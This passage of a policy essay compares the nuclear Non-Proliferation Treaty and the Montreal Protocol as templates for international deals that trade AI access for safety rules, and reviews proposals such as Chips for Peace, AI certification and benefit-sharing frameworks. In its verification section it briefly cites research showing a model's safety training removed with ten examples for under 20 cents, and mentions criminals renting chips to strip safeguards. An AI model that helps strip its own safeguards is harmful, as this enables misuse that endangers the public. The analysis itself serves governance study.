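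Most of the money comes from a fund with an annual target, and each member has a suggested share. The target rose from €69.8 million in 2015 to €96 million in 2024, when members paid 95 per cent of it. That year 111 states paid at least their full share, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing, though many of the 50 owed only a few thousand euros. Payments reached 99.6 per cent of the target in 2025, according to the G-77 and China (2026), but the programme's total new resources fell. The group mainly complains that the target is too low for the number of countries now asking for help.

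The programme does useful work unrelated to weapons. Health and nutrition, food and agriculture, and safety and security took the largest shares of spending in 2025, according to the EU's statement on technical cooperation to the IAEA's board (2026). The programme helps hospitals with radiotherapy, for example, and teaches laboratories to sterilise insect pests with radiation. But whether this honours the "fullest possible exchange" depends on what a government expected in 1968. Governments that wanted electricity have mostly had to buy reactors commercially.

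States can receive the assistance without joining the NPT. The IAEA is older than the treaty and helps its own members, some of which never signed it. The US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* lists the sums that went to non-parties between 1997 and 2007. A state that has joined the treaty can still lose help if the IAEA's board distrusts it. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* reports that when the board held back projects in Iran in the mid-2000s, Cuba, Indonesia and others protested that it was using the programme as a political tool. Western diplomats replied that the board could not support projects that might lead to proliferation.

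The International Atomic Energy Agency, which both inspects and assists, is short of money. At its June 2026 board meeting, its director general warned that it could pay for operations only until mid-August, and the EU repeated the warning with alarm.

### Disarmament on no timetable

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 today, so the nuclear-armed states did partly disarm. Most of the cuts came from deals that Washington and Moscow had their own reasons to make as the Cold War ended. The last of these treaties, New START, has expired without a successor.

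Non-nuclear states had their best chance to insist on more in 1995, when the NPT's 25-year term ended and members had to decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. They extended it indefinitely in return for disarmament commitments that included a treaty banning nuclear tests. Governments concluded the test ban the following year, but it has never entered into force. The Non-Aligned Movement now insists that the extension did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. That may be right in law, but the NPT no longer comes up for renewal, so the movement's members cannot withhold their votes to press for disarmament.

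Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The conference of May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The immediate cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran's nuclear ambitions and over attacks on Iranian facilities under safeguards. But Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five nuclear-armed states had already worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the text lost several references, including those to a successor to New START and to a moratorium on producing bomb material. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said afterwards that the armed states were wrong to assume that other states would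 keep their promises if the armed states did not keep theirs.

So far, though, that assumption has mostly held. The treaty has 191 members, and North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal. Even members who feel cheated benefit from their neighbours' restraint, and withdrawing would put that at risk. This weakens the case for expecting recipients to enforce a bargain on the leaders. The states without nuclear weapons benefited from their own restraint, so they kept it up for decades while the armed states delivered little of what they had promised.

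### Does civilian help spread the bomb?

Access could also have directly undermined restraint by teaching states how to build weapons. Political scientists have tested this statistically and reached apparently opposite results.

Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), compiled more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. After allowing for other influences such as military disputes, he found that countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme or acquire a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. The result held even for help that most people think harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help lowers the cost of a weapons programme, which makes a threatened government more tempted to start one. He supports this explanation with case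 studies of India and South Africa.

His data leave out the IAEA's own programme, which Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* using a dataset of technical cooperation projects since the early 1970s. They found that states receiving help related to the fuel cycle, such as uranium processing, were significantly more likely to pursue weapons. Most of the IAEA's help is of other kinds, so this finding is a warning about a small part of the programme and gives little reason to worry about projects such as cancer clinics.

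Miller looked at nuclear power instead. For each country and year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether a power reactor was operating or under construction and whether the country began a weapons programme. Countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons. Among countries that did pursue them, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed.

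Miller lists 28 countries that had nuclear energy programmes by 2009 and never actively pursued a bomb. Seven of the 17 countries that pursued one after 1954 had no energy programme at the time, including China, Israel and Libya. The other ten did, but the energy programme came before the pursuit of a bomb in only five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan), and only Argentina already had a power reactor running. Scholars still disagree about whether Argentina wanted a bomb.

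Miller gives two reasons why nuclear energy programmes might hold states back from building weapons, even though the programmes add to their technical skills. First, reactors, foreign contracts and inspectors attract the attention of intelligence agencies, so a parallel weapons project is easier to find. Iraq in the 1980s and North Korea got further before anyone noticed because they relied on secret facilities. Second, a country with nuclear power stations has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

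Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that cooperation can damage a weapons programme from within. In his main case, Tito's Yugoslavia, foreign contacts gave nuclear scientists other career options, including leaving the country.

The findings conflict less than they seem, because "civilian help" covers different things. Fuhrmann's agreements cover research reactors, like the one that produced India's plutonium, but Miller counts only power reactors. Miller notes that earlier statistical work, including Brown and Kaplow's, often found only a weak link between power reactors and weapons. So the evidence is fairly consistent that help closely tied to bomb material is risky, and that power reactors under modern safeguards are much less so. The evidence is weaker on general training and research, where Fuhrmann's result is the most worrying.

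None of the studies can fully settle cause and effect. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian agreements, which would make civilian help look more dangerous than it is. Suppliers also prefer to sell power stations to states they trust, which would make power stations look safer. Only 17 countries have pursued weapons since 1954, so reclassifying one or two can affect the results, and Miller's failure to find a significant effect does not prove there is none.

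Miller attributes the safety of nuclear power largely to the policies that worried officials adopted. His result therefore supports access that comes with inspection, export rules and a continuing need for foreign fuel. It doesn't show that access on its own makes a state more restrained, and the restraint might weaken if suppliers competed by relaxing their conditions.

### The ozone treaty's grace period and fund

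The Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and a few related chemicals. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans. The original treaty required rich countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year could delay each step by ten years. Members also had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and later had to stop exporting the chemicals to them and buying goods from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

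China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. Rich countries had caused nearly all the damage, and both governments objected to paying for the remedy just as their own citizens were beginning to buy refrigerators. They had leverage because both could make CFCs at home, and expanding production could eventually have undone much of what the rich countries achieved. They asked for money and for access to CFC substitutes, which Western chemical companies largely controlled.

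In London in June 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely and met most of the demand for money by creating the Multilateral Fund, which would pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of doing without the chemicals. A refrigerator factory, for instance, could claim for new foam-blowing equipment but not for an expansion it had planned anyway. The fund's committee has equal numbers of members from rich and developing countries, and a decision that goes to a vote needs a majority of each group.

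The London amendments tied restraint to access in a way the NPT never did. They stated that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the funding and technology transfer. If a developing country could not comply because this help fell short, it could notify the other members, who then had to meet and consider what to do. Until they met, nobody could start non-compliance proceedings against it over that failure.

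The fund's first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if other large countries joined, which in practice meant China and India. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. Both governments had made funding a condition of joining, and the donors had set money aside for them, so the fund very probably affected their decisions, though it is harder to say how much. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gives much of the credit to the trade limits, under which a country like China could lose markets for its appliances. That threat grew with each new member, while the fund addressed the complaint that the treaty was unfair. The trade limits and the fund probably worked better together than either would have alone.

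The United States opposed a new fund until shortly before the London meeting. It then agreed to one, but secured wording to prevent the fund from becoming a precedent for other environmental problems.

Technology was harder to obtain than money. Indian companies complained that foreign owners of substitute chemicals refused to license them or asked too high a price, and one Indian producer eventually developed its own process with a public laboratory. Private ownership of technology was an obstacle, as it had been for the technology code, but a smaller one here because the fund could pay for equipment and licences and some substitutes were fairly easy to make or buy.

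### What the parties delivered

Rich countries at first agreed only to halve their use of CFCs, but they brought the complete phase-out forward and finished it by 1996, apart from a few essential uses. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999 and end it by 2010, and nearly all did. Governments have now phased out about 99 per cent of controlled ozone-depleting chemicals. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and by the 2060s over the Antarctic.

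By the early 2020s donors had paid in more than $4 billion, and the fund had supported over 8,000 projects. Some of its largest payments went to China and India to close CFC factories. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end production by 2010, in annual instalments that depended on independent checks, and both countries finished early. The fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million, or about $322 million a year. That is more than twice the IAEA programme's yearly resources, for a much narrower task.

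Some producers also cheated. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one of the main CFCs had been rising since about 2012, although nobody was supposed to be making it. Air monitoring detected the increase, which did not appear in official production reports. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of it to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up enforcement, and emissions fell again.

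| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' restraint | Negotiations in good faith, with no dates | Dated cuts, which the leaders made first |
| Recipients' restraint | No weapons, from the day they join | The same phase-out, about ten years later |
| Access | A right to civilian technology and a small assistance programme | Payment of agreed extra costs |
| If the access falls short | No remedy | Other members must consider the case before starting proceedings over it |
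| Pressure on outsiders | Export conditions, with an exception for India | Limits on trade in the chemicals and some products |

The ozone treaty outperformed the nuclear one partly because of its drafting, but also because cutting CFCs was in the leaders' own interest. American officials calculated that the benefits from fewer skin cancers would far exceed the cost, even if no other country acted, and chemical companies could hope to sell the replacements. Nuclear-armed states, in contrast, believe that their weapons protect them, above all from each other. A dated schedule in Article VI might have embarrassed them more often, but it probably would not have made them disarm.

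On this point AI looks more like the nuclear case. A government that thinks more capable systems will give it a military or economic advantage has a reason to wait for a rival to stop first. That could change if officials came to believe that a system built by their own companies endangered their own population, whatever the rival did. They would then have a reason to limit it without waiting for anyone, as the United States had with CFCs.

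### Which features AI shares

The nuclear and ozone treaties cover materials that can be measured. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and customs officers can count drums of CFCs. AI chips are also physical goods. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each sensitive item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. That is why he and others model AI proposals on the nuclear regime. But as methods improve, the same number of chips can train a better model each year, while a given quantity of plutonium is no more dangerous than it was in 1970. Inspectors also cannot usefully count finished models, because they are only files. Belfield concedes that large algorithmic advances, or training spread over many sites, would weaken his case.

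**Available substitutes.** Under the ozone treaty, a family in Lucknow could still buy a refrigerator, with a different chemical inside. The substitute made restraint cheap enough for others to pay for, and each factory converted to use it served both access and restraint. AI has a partial equivalent, since a recipient could accept useful systems below the frontier instead of a large training cluster and lose little for now. But a frontier state wants the greater capability itself, so a weaker model is no substitute.

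**Verification.** Large training runs are hard to hide because they need visible power lines and cooling equipment. Belfield expects that the biggest run possible by 2030 would need about five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Outsiders can see that such a site exists but not what it is computing, and there is no equivalent of the air samples that exposed illegal CFCs. Engineers have proposed chips that could prove how much training they had done without revealing anything else. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, admits that existing chips would keep running for years without such features, but notes that the Montreal Protocol also tolerated a long transition. That comparison somewhat understates the risk, because an old refrigerator can release only the CFCs inside it, while enough old chips could train something new and dangerous. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty.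 According to Gomes, American prosecutors broke up one network that had moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips in about eight months.

Inspectors can use an instrument to tell power-station fuel from weapons material, because the fuel usually contains 3 to 5 per cent of the fissile form of uranium and a weapon around 90 per cent. The distinction breaks down at enrichment plants, which are the subject of most arguments about Article IV. A general-purpose AI model has this problem from the start, since the same knowledge of chemistry can help a student or a poisoner. Safety training is meant to separate the two uses, but it is easy to remove. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid it with ten examples and less than 20 cents' worth of computing, both in a model on its developer's own servers and in one with open weights. A developer can at least refuse to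 let customers retrain a model on its own servers, much as a fuel supplier can stop deliveries to a power station.

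## Proposals to trade AI access for acceptance of rules

Since 2023, researchers have drafted several bargains that would give poorer countries access to AI and bind members to safety rules. Most borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they would also require the leading AI states to regulate their own companies, a more immediate duty than the treaty's requirement to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Penalties that would work against those leading states are much harder to find in the proposals.

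### Exclusion as the penalty

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed an alliance whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and stop non-members from undercutting either commitment. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core because they contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the AI chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they accepted all three commitments, although O'Keefe left open whether the alliance should admit non-democracies such as China.

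The domestic rules would cover only catastrophic risks. Developers would test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and the agreement would not cover models without them. Companies could often still sell models that had such capabilities if they added safeguards. This is a mild form of leader restraint because it limits how companies deploy dangerous models without capping what they may build.

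The states that gain most from frontier AI would have to pay to share its benefits, partly to compensate other states for the burden of the rules. Recipients could choose among subsidised use of models, help adapting them, reserved computing capacity to run them, training and cash. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier chips and software.

O'Keefe worries that a recipient might take the chips or model weights and then leave. He therefore wants benefits that empower recipients but are "robust to their defection". It is hard to have both because access that a provider can cut off keeps the recipient dependent.

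A year earlier, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) had proposed a different kind of club, modelled on aviation. The UN's aviation body audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. A new International AI Organization would likewise certify countries and leave the supervision of companies to national regulators. Certified countries would refuse to import products that embody AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them chips.

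To be certified, a country would have to license the training of models above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. A small state could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, so that it would not have to pay for its own technical agency. The organisation, or a sister body, would also share safe AI technology. But most of the access in this plan is trade that members agree not to cut off, and the plan excludes military AI.

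Countries often prefer that others bear the cost of imposing sanctions. To address this, the design could require a state to write the trade bans into its own law before it was certified. Punishment would then happen by default unless governments acted to stop it. Trager and colleagues admit that this arrangement is fragile, because the exit of one large market could lead others to weaken their laws too.

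Belfield proposes rewarding countries that regulate AI with access to advanced chips. An International AI Agency would promote access and research and also check safeguards, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import advanced AI chips. Companies would have to notify their government of large training runs, and regulators could eventually refuse permission for runs they considered too risky, which would place a real limit on AI leaders. Recipient countries, however, would gain only permission to buy chips, which is worth little to a government that cannot afford them.

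### Looser packages

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists what countries could share: the inputs to AI development, the use of finished systems, or the money AI earns. The motives it discusses include economic growth and technological self-determination as well as a bargain over safety. In the version closest to a bargain, frontier states provide access only as long as recipients follow safety protocols.

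*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, Oxford, 2025) combines redistribution of AI's economic gains, technology transfer with training, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It defines benefit sharing as fair distribution and access "under conditions of safety". Richer countries and companies would supply money and technology, while the spread of dangerous capabilities would stay limited. The framework treats this limit as part of what makes sharing acceptable, whereas O'Keefe treats sharing more as something offered in exchange for the limit.

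Stauffacher models his plan on bank regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on shared standards for the banks whose failure could bring down the world's financial system and left most other banking rules to each country. His plan would likewise set binding rules only for AI systems above a high threshold of compute and capability. Below that threshold, countries would co-operate voluntarily on testing and incident reports, and keep full control of matters such as data policy and content.

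Under Stauffacher's proposal, developing countries would support the binding rules in return for help adapting open models, shared regional compute and publicly funded open models. His example of an open model is Switzerland's Apertus, whose developers published its weights, data and training method. He wants this access to be "real, funded, and early", because many developing countries think the nuclear treaty's promise of technology was none of these. The threshold would barely restrict these countries, so they would mainly contribute legitimacy. Stauffacher sets out no penalty for a state that breaks the rules.

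| Proposal | Who gives what | Who accepts limits | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | States that gain most from frontier AI fund models, compute, training or cash | All members, on dangerous frontier models | Expulsion and loss of frontier chips and software |
| Trager and colleagues | Certified states keep trade open, and an international body shares safe technology | All certified states, through licences | Bans on AI products and possibly on chips |
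| Belfield | Exporting states allow chip sales | All states that want to import the chips | No advanced chips |
| Dennis and colleagues, conditional version | Frontier states and companies share inputs, systems or money | Recipients, and others if the deal covers them | Loss of the shared benefits |
| Adan and colleagues | Those who gain from AI share money, technology and skills | Anyone who could spread dangerous capabilities | Depends on the sharing arrangement |
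| Stauffacher | Donors and development banks fund open models and regional compute | Developers above the threshold | None set out |

Cutting off chips works against a country that imports them, but it would not work against the United States, which controls much of the supply, and it would become less effective against China as Chinese companies learn to make their own. O'Keefe also admits that governments may be lenient with their national champions and even less willing to restrain AI they develop themselves.

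The import ban is the only penalty in these plans that recipients could use against a country leading in AI. If India, Brazil and the European Union refused AI products from an uncertified United States, American companies would lose large markets. But the buyers would lose the products, and many of their firms and ministries would have nothing as good to replace them. The threat is credible only if a large group of buyers makes it together.

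### When a recipient would join

A simple inequality can illustrate the choice a recipient faces. It joins if

pA + S ≥ C + F

p is the chance that the promised access arrives, A is the value of that access beyond what the state could get without joining, and S is the safety it gains from the leaders' restraint. The state weighs these against C, the cost of complying with the rules, and F, the value of the capability it forgoes. The numbers below are invented.

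Let A be 10, S be 2, C be 3 and F be 6. If the state is 90 per cent sure of delivery, it expects to gain 11 and lose 9, so it joins. If it is only 40 per cent sure, it expects to gain 6 and refuses. It needs to be at least 70 per cent sure to join, which is a lot of confidence to ask of governments that remember how vague the promises in the nuclear treaty were.

If the leaders drop their own restraint, S is zero, and the state only breaks even, at 9 against 9, even with a 90 per cent chance of delivery. To restore its earlier margin, the leaders would have to offer access worth about 12.2 instead of 10. In general, the extra access needed to replace leader restraint is S divided by p, so at a 40 per cent chance of delivery it would be 5 instead of 2.2. A leader with a poor record of keeping promises therefore has to offer more access to be excused from restraint. The extra access secures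 only the recipient's signature, because the recipient still faces the danger that the restraint would have reduced.

S should count only if the leaders' restraint depends on this particular state joining. A small country that expects the United States and China to limit themselves anyway could stay out and still benefit from the added safety without having to comply. This is one reason several of the proposals include penalties for states that don't join.

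Punishing outsiders also raises A, even if members offer nothing more. With the original numbers, a state that puts the chance of delivery at 60 per cent gains 8 and stays out. If members then ban chip sales to non-members, and this makes staying out worse by 3, A rises to 13. The state now gains 9.8 and joins. Open-weight models lower A because they improve what a state can get on its own.

The inequality is easiest to satisfy when the state has nothing to forgo. If F is zero, the state that refused at a 40 per cent chance of delivery would gain 6 against a burden of 3, and would sign readily. It would accept rules about reporting and security but lose no capability. A bargain could therefore collect many signatures quickly while requiring very little restraint from recipients.

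The size of F depends heavily on the compute threshold at which the rules begin. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals with regulatory thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed could perform 10²¹ operations in about a month, so the lowest threshold would apply to university laboratories. A data centre with 1,000 H100s would take about a month to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold that Trager and colleagues suggest. Under that threshold, the regional GPU pools that some Caribbean and African officials want would need licences, though this would be a small burden on a state if regulators granted them readily. The pools would not need licences under Stauffacher's threshold.

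Some proposals would restrict the leaders much more tightly. A treaty proposed by Tolga Bilge, and described by Scholefield and colleagues, would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit it entirely above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies would therefore be limited to about one two-hundredth of GPT-4's training compute, and even the joint laboratory could use only 25% more than GPT-4 did. Recipients would share in whatever safety the treaty brings. Few expect the leaders to agree to it, which is why offering access instead looks tempting.

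### What a signature does to the danger

If frontier developers account for 90% of the danger from AI, an agreement that all recipient states sign and obey can reduce the total danger by at most 10%, however generous the access. The 90% is another invented figure, and nobody knows the real one. But the most serious accidents O'Keefe describes, in which people lose control of a very capable system, would most likely begin with a developer in a frontier state.

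Signatures could still affect the other 90 units indirectly, for example through chip controls. Dennis and colleagues note that a frontier state could offer access to countries that help it enforce export restrictions. If a government stops its traders from reselling AI chips, a developer barred from buying them will find it harder to build a frontier model. For the United States, this help may be the most valuable thing many recipients can offer. However, it restrains only the leader's rival. It makes the world safer if the leader uses its larger lead to test its systems more carefully, but does much less if the leader doesn't.

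Chip controls can also make other governments less willing to co-operate. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-organised forum, argues that export controls have done little to stop the spread of AI and have weakened countries' willingness to take part in its governance. A Chinese forum has an obvious interest in saying so, but one of the report's two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, had also co-written the certification proposal, which envisages such controls. The two positions are compatible if the controls apply to any state that ignores agreed rules, but much harder to reconcile if one government chooses the targets according to its own rivalries.

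Recipients' promises matter more when the concern is misuse. A criminal group could rent chips in a country with no oversight and use them to remove a model's safeguards. Under the certification plan, the owner of a large data centre would have to refuse unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models. An engineered virus or a cyberattack could cause harm anywhere, so a country that prevents this kind of misuse protects others as well as itself. The plan would still miss some misuse, because adapting an open model often takes far fewer than 1,000 chips, and a small group could do it below any sensible licensing threshold.

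Access might also persuade some states not to build frontier systems. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States support useful AI applications abroad to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute" (CNAS (2025)). This proposal comes closest to securing restraint from recipients without a treaty. A health ministry that already has a good diagnostic service has less reason to fund a national model. The plan also preserves the American lead, and the think tank wants safeguards to keep Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates from overtaking the United States in AI compute. A government that wants its own model for prestige or security would probably not settle for applications.

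### Whether sharing calms a race

The most ambitious claim for access is that it could slow the race between states. Dennis and colleagues argue that a country will take fewer risks to win if it expects a decent share of the benefits even after losing. They add that some kinds of sharing could make a race worse, citing a formal model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022).

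In this model, two states compete to be the first to use a technology that brings a decisive military or political advantage. Both gain knowledge over time, partly by luck, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, use the most capable version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The most capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

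A lagging state's behavior depends on how far behind it is and how much it fears the leader's victory. A state that is very far behind does not try to win, because it has little chance even if it cuts corners. A state that is closer but only moderately hostile to the leader also holds back from the risky technology unless it catches up. In both cases the shared danger is greater once the gap has closed, so closing it through technology sharing could start a race that the lagging state would otherwise have stayed out of.

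The result reverses if the two states are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly capable. The laggard then gambles on an unsafe version while it is behind, because that is its only chance of winning, and the danger falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner just far enough behind that only cheating could win the race. In the model, more hostility never makes either state safer.

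Sharing safety knowledge can also raise the total risk, because when a dangerous technology becomes a little safer, a state may use a more powerful version that it would previously have avoided. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the risk. That level is lower for very hostile rivals, so safety research is more likely to help them than to help states on better terms.

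Most of the Global South is outside this model, or at its far edge. GPU hours for a university in Nairobi would not make Kenya a contender for a decisive advantage. Large clusters in the Gulf, or near-frontier weights given to a capable rival, might well change who is in the race, but these are also the offers large enough to persuade a capable state to give something up. Offering access is therefore least likely to add a competitor when the recipient is a state whose restraint matters least.

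Experimental evidence gives some support to the worry about frustrated laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Players who were behind chose it more often, and players' choices also depended on whether their opponent had just played safe. If governments behave similarly, helping a laggard could make it more careful. But a government advised by generals and companies may not act like a volunteer in a game, and the model suggests that states far enough behind would stop competing.

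*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents another model, in which states that discover they are close in capability cut back on safety to win. A bargain that pairs access with inspections would reveal more about what each side can do. This would help to catch cheating, but it could also alarm two rivals who had each thought they were well ahead.

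*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines an exchange of technology for restraint. The leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries, and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Both save effort, since the laggard does not have to repeat the leader's research or its mistakes. This deal can hold in some cases where paying the laggard to stay out of the race would fail.

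Regular payments fail because the leader keeps advancing and has no reason to go on paying once the laggard can no longer compete. The laggard can foresee this, so it never agrees. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge avoids both problems because it keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the deal. According to Stafford and Trager, such a deal can sometimes hold even if the two sides cannot fully monitor each other.

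This is the best theoretical case for trading access for restraint, but it covers only some recipients. If the benefits of everyday AI progress are small, a leader can persuade a laggard that is far behind to stay out of the race. If those benefits are large and winning the race also matters a lot, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to bargain. The second case seems closer to the present because companies already make so much money from AI. Most developing countries cannot threaten to build a frontier model if the United States stops supplying them. Subsidised compute hours also resemble the regular payments that fail in the model, because they leave the recipient no closer to the frontier when they end.

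### Objections to sharing, and the answers

Dennis and colleagues list five objections to benefit sharing: it may be redundant, intractable, dangerous, limited by geopolitics, or a tool of coercion. They think none of these rules out benefit sharing, but they expect the drawbacks of some schemes to outweigh the benefits.

Sharing access to AI would be redundant if markets spread it anyway. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded one family of open models by early 2025, and the price of using the leading models was falling quickly. But a month of fairly modest use of a leading commercial model still cost about $18, or 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Cheaper models help with this, but not with the lack of reliable internet access, which affected about a third of the world's people. The objection is therefore strong against subsidies for chatbots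 in countries with good connections, but weak against spending on cables, electricity and training. It also applies to a bargain over rules, since nobody will accept a burdensome limit in return for something the market is about to deliver.

Doubts about whether anyone would pay are harder to answer. In 2023 only five of 31 donor countries met the UN's target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. Companies owe duties to their shareholders, and governments have voters who may prefer to spend the money at home. One suggestion is a "Windfall Clause", under which AI companies would commit, before the money exists, to give away part of any profits above some very high level. OpenAI made a related commitment early on, capping investors' returns and passing the excess to its non-profit parent, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investment. Early promises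 are easy to make, but they probably need to be legally binding if they are to be kept.

Dennis and colleagues answer this objection mainly by proposing to start small. Donors could pay now for digital infrastructure and for narrow applications in farming or health, which carry little risk and could build trust. This is sensible development policy, but it is less useful as the opening of a bargain over restraint, because such low-risk aid does not require any restraint in return.

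The danger from sharing comes partly from misuse and partly from the extra competition already described. The proposed answer to misuse is to control how recipients use what they receive. Developers can keep a model on their own servers and limit how customers modify it. Cloud providers can check what kind of work their chips are doing. Future chips might enforce limits themselves, but engineers have yet to show that this would be reliable. These controls are reasonable for systems that could help someone make a weapon, but they also take away some of the independence that many recipients want, so each improvement in safety lowers the value of A.

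Geopolitics limits the sharing of AI most when the technology is most important. A frontier state that sees a system as a source of military strength will not want to give others access to it, and may also restrict exports of chips and weights. It could withhold the capabilities most relevant to security and share the rest, but this is difficult with general-purpose models, and what remains may be less useful. The interests of donors and recipients sometimes coincide, however. An American company that gains customers in Indonesia serves the US government's aims and may also improve Indonesian services.

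Sharing scarce compute could slow the frontier slightly, because leading developers could not use the chips that go to recipients. Dennis and colleagues list this among the reasons leading states might object, and note that some people would welcome a slower pace. But the amounts are far too small for access to restrain the leaders by itself. On the estimates given earlier, a gift of 100,000 H100s would increase Africa's stock of AI chips more than sevenfold and take about 0.6 per cent of the world's compute. Frontier developers would hardly notice, and manufacturers would soon replace the chips.

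These proposals are most open to the objection that they are coercive. A frontier state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. The recipient would have to make concessions to get something it could previously buy. Terms that were fair at first could also become coercive once hospitals and tax offices depended on a foreign model. Dennis and colleagues want recipients to help design any scheme and donors to give credible assurances. O'Keefe goes somewhat further and says that recipients should be "in the driver's seat" when deciding which benefits to ask for. Neither answer removes the imbalance, because a government that helped shape the scheme can still lose access.

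### Access as something owed

Some critics reject the idea of an exchange. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) object to the term "benefit sharing" because "sharing" can conceal dependence and "benefit" leaves out how much the profits rest on extraction. On this view, a frontier company that offers poorer countries a discount is returning a small part of what it took and should not ask for anything more.

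Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that developing countries have often missed out on the benefits of earlier arrangements. These countries have provided genetic material for medical research and have often not received the vaccines and treatments that resulted. Governments declared that space exploration should benefit all humankind, but most countries gained little capacity to use space. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect the same to happen with AI if the United States and China use access mainly to recruit allies. They would rather see developing countries make demands together, perhaps led by India, whose huge market gives it bargaining power.

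Some of the people who argue about justice also design bargains. Wiaterek and Snoeij later helped write the Oxford framework, which includes safety conditions. Jake Effoduh, who has argued that human rights law obliges states to close the AI divide, co-wrote the GovAI report. In a single article, O'Keefe calls it a "moral imperative" to use AI's gains to lift the whole world economy and proposes cutting off states that break the rules.

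Whether access is owed or traded makes a practical difference. If frontier states owe it and actually provide it, recipients get it whether or not they sign anything. Access then becomes part of their outside option, so A falls to zero. With the numbers used above, a recipient that gave up capability would lose 9 and gain only 2 from leader restraint, so it would refuse. Even if the rules required only reporting and security, it would lose 3 and still refuse. Supporters of a binding agreement would have to reduce the burden of the rules or make them valuable in themselves, for example by giving recipients incident warnings they could not get otherwise.

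Frontier states could reply that an obligation nobody enforces is worth less than a bargain both sides want to keep. The failure of the technology code gives this argument some support. But developing countries have also seen bargains go badly, and a trade is unfair in its own way when one party is much more desperate than the other. A debt-ridden government might accept conditions that its citizens would reject if the country were less indebted, so its agreement would be weak evidence that the terms were just.

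A duty to provide access can allow some conditions. Requiring a data centre to guard against theft protects people in other countries, and a recipient can accept this without treating access as a favour. Requiring the recipient to buy from one country's companies or support its position at the UN protects nobody from AI. A promise not to train large models is harder to classify. It is a shared safety rule if every state makes it, including the frontier states. But if only the recipients make it, they give up a capability that the givers keep, in exchange for access they were already owed.

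## India's subsidised public compute

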